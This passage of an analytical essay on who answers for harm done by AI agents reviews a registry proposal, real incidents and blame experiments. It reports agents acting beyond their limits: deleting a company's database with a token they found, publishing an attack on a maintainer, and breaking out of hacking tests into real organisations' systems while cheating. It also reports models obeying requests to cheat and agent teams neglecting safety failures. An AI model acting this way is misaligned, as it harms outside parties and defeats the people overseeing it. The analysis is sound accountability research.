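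Under the proposed *Autonomy Under Law Architecture*, an independent registry would record each AI system as a legal object, comparable to a registered ship, and tie it to one or more identified legal persons. A *smart legal instrument*, a legal document that software can also apply, would be cryptographically attached to the system and set out what it may do. Before each action, a program would check the action against this document and the law then in force.

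The entry for the baker's agent would name the bakery, and the document might limit the agent's spending and forbid it to use other firms' confidential papers. If the agent then drafted an offer based on a file marked confidential, the check could block the offer faster than any human supervisor could, giving the baker a form of control. The check would be less reliable if the price list were not marked confidential. A rule written in advance can fail because the person writing it must foresee at least the kind of thing the agent might do.

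The registry would do more for the closed bakery. The architecture provides for revocation, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch", but somebody has to remember that an agent exists to revoke its authority, and nobody at the bakery did. A credential that expires automatically avoids this problem. If the agent's authority had lasted 30 days and only an officer of a registered company could renew it, the credential would have lapsed before the ownerless agent did its damage in the third month after the bakery closed. A mill that dealt only with registered agents would then have ignored its offer.

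If the credential had been valid for a year, the mill would have accepted it. Short terms are safer but inconvenient for a firm with hundreds of agents, which will want to automate renewal. Automatic renewal defeats the purpose, because the renewal program, like the agent, can keep running after the company has closed. The registry would therefore have to either require a person to confirm each renewal or check the commercial register itself and cancel the credentials of closed companies. Neither precaution would compensate anyone for harm the agent did before its credential expired.

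Unknown principals are harder to deal with, because somebody who rents a server under a false name will not register an agent under his own. A registry can hinder him only if others turn unregistered agents away. Blycha and colleagues discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. But if the agent writes to the mill by ordinary email and signs with a human name, the mill has no reason to ask for a credential. To prevent this, the mill would have to demand proof of identity from everyone who writes to it, including people, which would reduce their privacy. Agents that can copy themselves are also harder to register, because each copy would need its own entry or a reliable link to the original's.

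Blycha and colleagues argue that without such infrastructure courts will be unable to trace who should be liable. The court cases so far do not support this, since the injured party knew whom to sue. The case for a registry is good only for agents that act across many companies or outlast their owners, and only if the registered principal can pay damages. A fraudster could register his agent to a company with €100 in the bank. The rival would then know whom to sue but would still be €39,900 short, unless the registry also required insurance or a deposit.

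## Incidents in which AI systems did what nobody had ordered

Few courts have applied these laws to an AI agent yet, so recorded incidents are the best evidence of how people settle responsibility in practice. The incidents can be compared by who set the task, whether this kind of act was foreseeable, whether anyone could have stopped it, how long it took to identify the principal, and who answered for the harm.

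### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber clearly owned the car and had set its task. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also kept the car's built-in emergency braking switched off while its own software was driving, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene in an emergency.

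The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone. The board concluded that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its weak supervision of its drivers, since people are known to stop paying attention when a machine usually gets things right. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Vasquez was nevertheless the only person convicted, while Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

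People in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human can likewise absorb the blame when a complex system fails, even if she had little control over it, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame went to the operators, although their control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

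Vasquez is an imperfect example of Elish's idea. She had a brake pedal, a clear duty and enough time to act, so she deserved some blame. The idea applies better to the people who escaped blame. Prosecutors did not charge whoever removed the second crew member and switched off the emergency brake, though those decisions made a lapse of attention more likely and more dangerous. A prosecutor choosing whom to charge cannot assign each party a percentage of the fault, as the Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* could for the driver and the company.

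A moral crumple zone also requires a human close to the machine. As AI agents have taken on longer tasks, they have often worked without anyone assigned to monitor them as Vasquez was assigned to monitor the car.

### A coding agent that confessed

In late April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent came from the company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent also deleted the backups stored with the database. Some of his customers could not run their businesses without the software. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), it took 30 hours to get the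 business running again.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and "fixed" it by deleting the storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed the deletion.

The agent's principal was clearly Crane's own company, PocketOS. He blamed Cursor's agent, the hosting company Railway, and an industry that he accused of marketing AI safety faster than it delivers it. But PocketOS had left a powerful token within the agent's reach. Cursor could have required a human's approval before any irreversible action, and Railway could have kept the backups where the same command would not delete them. This exact deletion may have surprised all three companies, but it is foreseeable that an agent might misuse a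 credential. It is a case of many hands, since at least three companies could have prevented the loss.

The agent's written confession adds little. People take an employee's confession seriously partly because it exposes her to consequences, but Cursor's agent had no job or money to lose. The confession is also poor evidence of what happened, because a language model produces such an explanation afterwards, and it can be wrong. The Verge advises readers to treat the details with caution for this reason. A headline about a confessing machine still draws attention away from the people who set up the token and the backups, much as a driver who is at fault can draw attention away from a car company.

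Railway repaired much of the damage. ChatAI reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, joined the public discussion of Crane's post and helped to restore data within an hour. The post drew 4.5 million views, and a customer with less publicity might have waited longer. Even when a company helps, there still needs to be a rule about who has to pay.

### An agent whose operator stayed anonymous

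The principal was much harder to find in a case from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The project required a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's history and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

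Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He could read everything the agent had written but could not tell who was running it. The agent used OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on a home computer without proving who they are. He asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if necessary.

About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The operator described the agent as a social experiment meant to find and fix problems in scientific software, and denied having ordered the post or read it before publication. But the operator also shared the agent's standing instructions, which included having strong opinions and not backing down. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

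If this account is true, the operator did not intend the attack but was far from blameless. Somebody who sends a combative agent to deal with strangers and barely supervises it should expect it to start a quarrel. The operator could have switched it off at any moment but left it running for days after the post appeared. Shambaugh got an explanation and an apology of sorts, which is part of what people want when they hold someone responsible. He did not get a name, so he had nobody to sue unless a court could force one of the services the agent had used to reveal the account holder. He also had only the operator's word about their intentions, the complication Krook predicted for anonymous users.

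### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the platform's infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had a detailed log of what the agents had done, with more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model they ran on or who had started them. The principal, a well-known company with large resources, remained unknown for a few days. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and apologised to its users for any disruption.

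In its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. A log full of attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a victim. The company then completed the analysis with an openly available model on its own machines.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the exercises.

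Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The company had given them hacking exercises that they were supposed to solve inside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) explains how these exercises contributed to the attack. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the intrusion. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating. They carried on because they had read about the public version of the test, which, unlike OpenAI's, also checks how the answer was found. The break-in did not improve their scores.

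In its logged reasoning, one agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because of its goal. Other agents concluded that the activity was unethical and took no part in it. So the intrusion went beyond the task according to some of the agents' own reasoning. The agents were hacking because they had been instructed to, and little held them back because OpenAI had decided to run them without safeguards, but neither the instruction nor that decision was an order to break into another company.

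OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. In late May, more than six weeks earlier, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access. In early July, after agents overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an investigation, fixed what it found and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating or what this meant. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded earlier to some of the early signals.

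Matthias described makers who could not know what their machine would do. At OpenAI, by contrast, one group had noticed the warning signs, but the information did not reach the group with the power to stop the tests in a form it understood. Perhaps no single employee had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires, but the company as a whole did, and it had designed the channels through which its teams communicated.

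OpenAI could also have stopped the agents. It already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its monitoring as of August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company had improved those monitors with hindsight, however, so the version available in July might have done worse. OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during these exercises by a factor of more than 100. Running a hacking test without such protections is defensible, because the point is to learn what the model can do, but it makes containment and supervision more important. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov,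 2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that the developers had not watched their agents in real time.

It took about nine days to connect the intrusion to its principal, OpenAI. The agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI began an internal investigation after an alert on 19 July and made the connection the next day. Its first announcement stressed that its security team had discovered the activity. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. Both accounts can be true, and in either case Hugging Face learned whose agents they were because OpenAI investigated and then told it.

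### Repairs, demands and lawsuits

Hugging Face did most of the repairs to its own systems. It closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI helped to investigate, and gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets defenders use its models for security work. OpenAI also restricted access to the research model that had led the intrusion and paused part of its training of new models. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, which the company described as a significant cost. The pause may prevent future harm, but it did not compensate Hugging Face.

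OpenAI's July announcement contained no apology and no offer of money. By 26 August, OpenAI was writing that the incident "should never have occurred". It described the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed", but it had never suggested that the models should answer for the incident instead of the company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the complete records of what the agents had done. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Delangue did not threaten to go to court, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI held most of the evidence needed to judge how careless it had been. Delangue's request for the records illustrates that a victim may lack such evidence even when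 it knows who the principal is.

Public authorities were more willing to confront OpenAI. On 3 August, 15 states demanded an explanation from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, accusing OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation in September, and California filed a lawsuit in November.

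Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that the agents had not attacked, filed the first private lawsuit over the attack against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to LASST, about 700 agents took part. LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI and the agents it builds from entering other people's computers without permission. It claims the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. Hugging Face is not a party, and LASST is not asking for damages. An OpenAI spokesperson called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

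LASST's claim depends partly on what the agents or OpenAI's people knew. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. The second allegation is more useful because software has no knowledge in the legal sense, though it will be difficult to prove. The warnings from May and July are good evidence of carelessness, but to show wilful blindness, LASST would probably have to prove that people at OpenAI suspected that agents might break into other companies' systems and chose not to find out.

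### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

In June, OpenAI's models accessed several Australian government websites without authorisation, again during training and testing. Unlike Hugging Face, the government did not know that it had been attacked until OpenAI told it. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and informed the authorities only in September, through a general email address. One of the systems was a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not reach anyone's medical records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and complained that the government had heard about it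 almost three months late.

This time OpenAI apologised outright. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, it said "We are sorry" for both the access and its response. It promised money for better cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers to answer for the incident, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports. OpenAI had thanked Hugging Face, which suffered the more serious intrusion, for its collaboration. A government can summon an executive and decide where data centres may go, so a company that hopes to do business in the country has good reason to apologise.

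OpenAI's first disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected. The earliest case dated from April. In the most serious one, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic found the cases on 23 and 24 July and contacted the victims on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

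Anthropic's instructions had caused some of the trouble. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but its contractor Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left a connection open because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The models therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise at first. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real. An older model also realised this but carried on. A third suspected early on that its target was real, but then persuaded itself that it was not.

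On 30 July Anthropic judged these cases to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train the models to act as intended. A month later Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to weak operational security and to two faults in the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. By then the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model to which it had deliberately given internet access, so an open connection could not explain that case. The revised explanation matters for responsibility because Irregular would share the blame for a faulty environment, but only Anthropic trained the models.

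Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is generous to the contractor, but the words "as if" mean that Anthropic did not admit liability. When Meta confirmed a similar incident on 6 August, it instead blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the same contractor, in a statement that Shepparton News quotes. The model had reportedly altered the internal systems of a company that Meta did not name. According to The News, Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that no issues remained open. Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts.

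A customer is generally not liable for an independent contractor's methods, so Meta's emphasis on Irregular's role could matter in court. But Meta had supplied a model capable of breaking into a company, and checking the test environment beforehand would have been a modest precaution. The injured company can sue both Meta and Irregular. The two might argue for years about how to divide the damages, but that dispute would not mean that neither was liable.

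### Who noticed first

None of these systems was ownerless. Each had at least one principal at the time it acted, so none supports the argument for legal personhood that starts from agents with nobody behind them. The longest delays came where the injured party depended on the principal to come forward:

| Incident | Who first noticed the act | When the injured party learned who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
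| Tempe crash | People at the scene | At once |
| PocketOS deletion | Its own user | At once |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Shambaugh | Anonymous message after about a week; no name |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face | After nine or ten days |
| Australian government websites | OpenAI | After almost three months |
| Anthropic's three cases | Anthropic | Up to three months later; one victim not yet reached by 30 July |

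These cases suggest that the main difficulty in holding principals responsible is identifying them. Their claim to have lacked knowledge or control is weak, because somebody had usually received a warning or left out an available safeguard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta keep logs, have reputations to protect and can afford to investigate. If the operator who hid from Shambaugh had run the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the company might still be trying to find out who was responsible.

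The rate of incidents in Anthropic's review works out to one for every 47,000 runs. Those runs were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards removed, so the rate could be far too high for an agent with an ordinary task such as buying flour. It could also be too low, since it includes only the incidents that the reviewers found. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible incidents, many of which may turn out to be trivial. No developer has published a comparable count for agents in ordinary businesses.

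Disclosure is also selective. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, and OpenAI went public after Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents. If Hugging Face had been less alert, all of these break-ins might have stayed unknown. Companies also have mixed motives for publishing, since an admission can bring lawsuits but also advertises how capable a model is. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought OpenAI's first announcement was more public relations than confession.

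Incidents involving an ownerless agent would be especially likely to be missing from such a record. Anthropic's victims and Australia found out because a principal checked its logs and told them, and an agent whose company no longer exists has nobody to do that.

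## Experiments on blame and delegation

Experimenters can test how much a machine's autonomy affects the blame its principals receive by varying the autonomy and keeping the rest of a story the same. Recorded incidents differ in too many ways to show this. In most of these experiments, groups of volunteers read versions of a story that differ in one or two details and rate how much each party is to blame. In others, researchers record what people do when they are paid to delegate a task.

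### When the machine chooses the means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States a story about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. One group read that the user had ordered the hacking, and on average they gave him 87 points of blame out of 100 and the AI system 47. A second group read that he had only told the system to make money and that it chose hacking by itself, and they gave him 50 and the system 74. A third group read that the system had chosen the goal as well, and they gave almost the same scores as the second group.

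Both the user's request and the machine's autonomy changed as blame fell from 87 to 50, so the fall alone doesn't show that autonomy releases the principal. A user who orders a crime is guiltier than one who asks for money, whoever carries it out. When the user had not asked for anything illegal, giving the machine more autonomy did not change his blame. His score of 50 was still far from zero, and these participants would probably have blamed the baker to some extent too, since her instruction was just as innocent.

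Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles. When an AI system told a person to make money and he decided to hack the accounts, participants gave him 94 points, 20 more than they had given the AI system for the same decision. The AI system that gave the instruction got 26 points, about half as many as a human user got for the same instruction.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested whether people assign responsibility differently when a machine acts instead of a person. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about the bombing of surrendering soldiers, in which a general had sent the aircraft. Half the participants read about a human pilot and half about an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but in the United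 States and Germany its average rating was still above the middle of the scale. In all three countries, they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI system.

Sparrow had expected people to balk at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, but these participants did not. This result does not affect his other claim, that blaming the general would be unfair, because that claim is about what the general deserves.

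Going by one study, people would probably blame the baker less than if she had told her agent to use the rival's prices. Going by the other, they might blame her more than if she had hired a human buyer who used them, but that study used a story about a war crime, so it is weak evidence about buying flour.

### How a description can halve the blame

In a further study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI system's developer to the scenario, who had skipped the security tests. Participants gave the developer a large causal role, about equal to the AI system's. Their ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI system hardly changed. The developer's fault was new information, so lowering the user's rating could be reasonable.

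In another variation, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28. This drop is harder to defend, because the user had done exactly the same thing. Participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame, since they could have given everybody 100.

Describing a user's software in more detail doesn't halve the blame he deserves. At least one of the two averages must therefore be wrong about what he deserves, and a survey can't show which. The experiment does show that a company facing public anger stands to gain by presenting its product as a chain of separate parts.

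### Two drivers who both fail

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI system more than its innocent user, but people who judge car crashes often blame the human more than the machine. Awad and Levine (2020) described crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was driving well and the backup wrongly took over, the 786 participants in the first study blamed the backup, with no reliable difference between human and machine backups.

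The result changed when both drivers made a mistake, the main driver by failing to swerve and the backup by failing to step in. Participants then gave the human about 17 points more blame than the machine on a 100-point scale. A machine as main driver received a blame score of 68 when the backup was another machine and 57 when the backup was a human. Participants rated either the car or the company that made it, so the human's presence reduced the blame on the company too. This fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, and the crash in Tempe had the same structure.

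Participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five of Awad and Levine's studies, but the size of the difference varied a great deal. It was under 3 points in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants. A lawyer could not safely assume that a jury would blame a machine less than a human by any particular amount.

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, participants rated humans and machines as equally competent. This rules out the explanation that people excused the machine because they expected less of it. Participants also put some blame on passengers in fully automated cars, who could do nothing, and on the makers of ordinary cars whose human drivers had made the mistake. People may give a little blame to anyone a questionnaire asks about, in which case a low blame score for an AI system is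 weak evidence that they hold it responsible.

The car studies and the hacking study conflict less than they appear to. The human driver neglected a duty to watch the road, while the user who asked for money broke no rule. In both cases, participants seem to have looked for wrongdoing before they considered which party was a machine.

### The wish to punish a machine

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 US residents about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, in medicine or in war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.4 for the machines and 2.4 for the humans. Yet participants mostly doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or satisfy the demand for retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay damages.

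In Lima and colleagues' data, participants who believed more strongly that a machine could reform were no more willing to punish it, but those who expected punishment to achieve deterrence or retribution were. This is evidence against their suggestion that people may have wanted to punish machines to correct them, which they based on participants' belief that machines could learn from their mistakes.

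The story described each agent as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". Autonomy made participants slightly more willing to punish the agent, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their answers. When the machine was completely autonomous, participants blamed the supervisor less and the manufacturer and the other parties more. For these participants, autonomy shifted some responsibility between principals but did not release principals as a group.

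The results support Danaher's prediction of a retribution gap, but they can't answer Kraaijeveld's objection, in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, that wanting to punish someone doesn't justify it. A government could use a survey to predict that the public will be angry if nobody goes to prison after a crash, but not to determine who, if anyone, deserves to go.

It is less clear whether people blame machines because they see a mind in them. Carro and Lagnado cite 2024 work by Joo in which people who attributed more of a mind to an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable. But Lima and colleagues' participants wanted to punish machines they considered barely aware of their own actions. In a later American study of mock jurors, people who credited everyday AI systems with more self-control or feeling were at most slightly more likely to blame the system in the story.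 However, that study measured a general attitude to AI, and a system with a name and a friendly voice might produce a stronger effect.

### Where jurors put the machine's share

The same study of jurors, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested how people reassign an AI system's share of the blame when the law doesn't let it bear any. Its 199 participants each judged two of four cases, one of which concerned an AI system that deleted a business's data. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Then they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

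About 36% of the participants had given the AI system some fault in at least one case. Three of them had started by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One then moved the whole 15% to the deployer. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%.

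Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of blame to the victim or the user "blame leakage". Their broader measure assumes that the deployer should absorb the AI system's whole share of the blame. By that measure, leakage occurred in 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the system. The figure drops to 27% if participants may raise all the other shares in proportion. The lower figure is safer because the higher one may count a merely proportional increase as leakage. Even 27% may be too high, because there was no control group to show how often people change their answers anyway. All the participants heard that the AI system could not bear fault.

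Leakage can cost victims their compensation. Under the American rule of *contributory negligence*, a victim who bears any fault recovers nothing, so a juror who shifts a few points of fault from the machine to a blameless victim defeats the claim. This would not be visible in real verdicts, because no verdict form lists the AI system as a party. A judge could reduce the risk by telling jurors from the start to treat the system's acts as the deployer's. Some participants already reasoned this way. One assigned the AI system less fault for leaking a manuscript because the deployer was responsible for teaching it not to.

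### Paying less for a machine's mistake

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment with 149 people in Germany that used real money rather than hypothetical blame. Participants solved picture puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. For some the delegate was another person, and for others it was an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. The participants affected could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

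When the bonus was lost, people who had relied on their own answers received an average of €0.85, and those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. Delegating to a person brought no significant advantage. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment.

The evidence for this is thin. The average response to failure was a small reward, so "less punishment" meant a reward 44 cents larger. The result only just reached statistical significance. Feier and colleagues also tested the two groups separately and found a significant effect in only one, which does not prove that the groups differ. The failure was also an honest mistake on a puzzle, whereas Kneer and Christen's story involved a war crime, and using a machine made the principal look worse.

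Participants did not try to exploit the advantage either. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they doubted their own answers, which is a good reason to delegate.

Language models make delegation easier to hide. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated about 41% of their decisions to a model when others couldn't tell, and this did not lower payoffs. When people knew that a model was deciding, they were about as generous towards someone who had chosen to use it as towards someone it had replaced at random, so choosing to delegate brought no extra penalty in these games.

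### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found much larger effects on what principals ask for. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could profit by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it. In two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, the shares who chose honest reporting were almost identical:

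| How the participant reported | What the participant had to do | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each roll | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | State which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Through training examples | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data | About 50% |
| Through a vague goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

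The last figure needs some care because participants counted as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy. Moving it a single notch towards profit counted as partial cheating, and someone who did so may have meant something milder than someone who wrote a rule to report a 1 as a 6. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers actually reported.

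The experimenters' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague goal lets them profit without spelling out the lie. This is plausible, but participants' answers about their feelings showed no clear pattern. The experimenters assigned how participants gave instructions, so the results show that people cheat more when given a vague method, but not whether they seek one out in order to cheat.

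This weakens the principal's excuse of not knowing what the machine would do. Someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" in a task where only lying raises the profit has a fair idea that the machine will lie. The baker's case is different because an agent can cut a flour bill honestly, and her vague instruction is no evidence that she wanted anything else. The deployer bears more responsibility because it designed the way she gives instructions and could have asked her which methods she would accept.

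In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions in the die game asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. About half the human agents refused requests to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Among the language models, Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of these requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98%. In a second game, in which participants could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models obeyed less often but still more often than people did.

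A principal who switches from a human employee to a machine therefore loses the safeguard of the employee's conscience. The most effective replacement was a flat ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness worked less well. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the findings about principals' behaviour do not become outdated in the same way.

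Delegation can also make people behave more prosocially. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who could choose a human agent to share out money tended to pick the one who gave away least. The temptation to have someone else act selfishly on one's behalf therefore predates AI, and its strength seems to depend on whether the task rewards selfishness and how openly the principal must ask for it.

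### Agents that leave safety to one another

Principals increasingly delegate to teams of AI agents, which divide the work among themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

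A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

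Teams seem to have done worse because their agents looked for and dealt with failures less. In the transcripts, agents in teams tested the finished program less often and so found fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, after experiments in which bystanders were slower to help when others were present. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The gap fell to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

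That calculation shows a correlation, and it depends on another Claude model, which had access to each run's outcome when it read the transcripts. On the news task, the same behaviour explained the gap consistently for only one model. All the agents were also Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

The attempted remedies are better evidence, because the experimenters introduced them deliberately. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anybody's code. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

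"Responsibility" here means an assigned job, and an AI agent assigned to lead on safety deserves no more blame than any other program. But a person or a company decides how a team of agents divides its work. There is now evidence that agents overlook dangers outside their own tasks, so a deployer that puts no agent in charge of safety will find it harder to claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

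## Proposals to make the AI system a legal person

The mock jurors who had assigned part of the fault to an AI system had to take it back, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot owe anybody damages. Some lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists would change the law on this point. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI system causes a harm for which no person or company is responsible.
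2. The law needs someone to hold liable for that harm.
3. The AI system can fill that place.
4. The law should therefore make the AI system a legal person.

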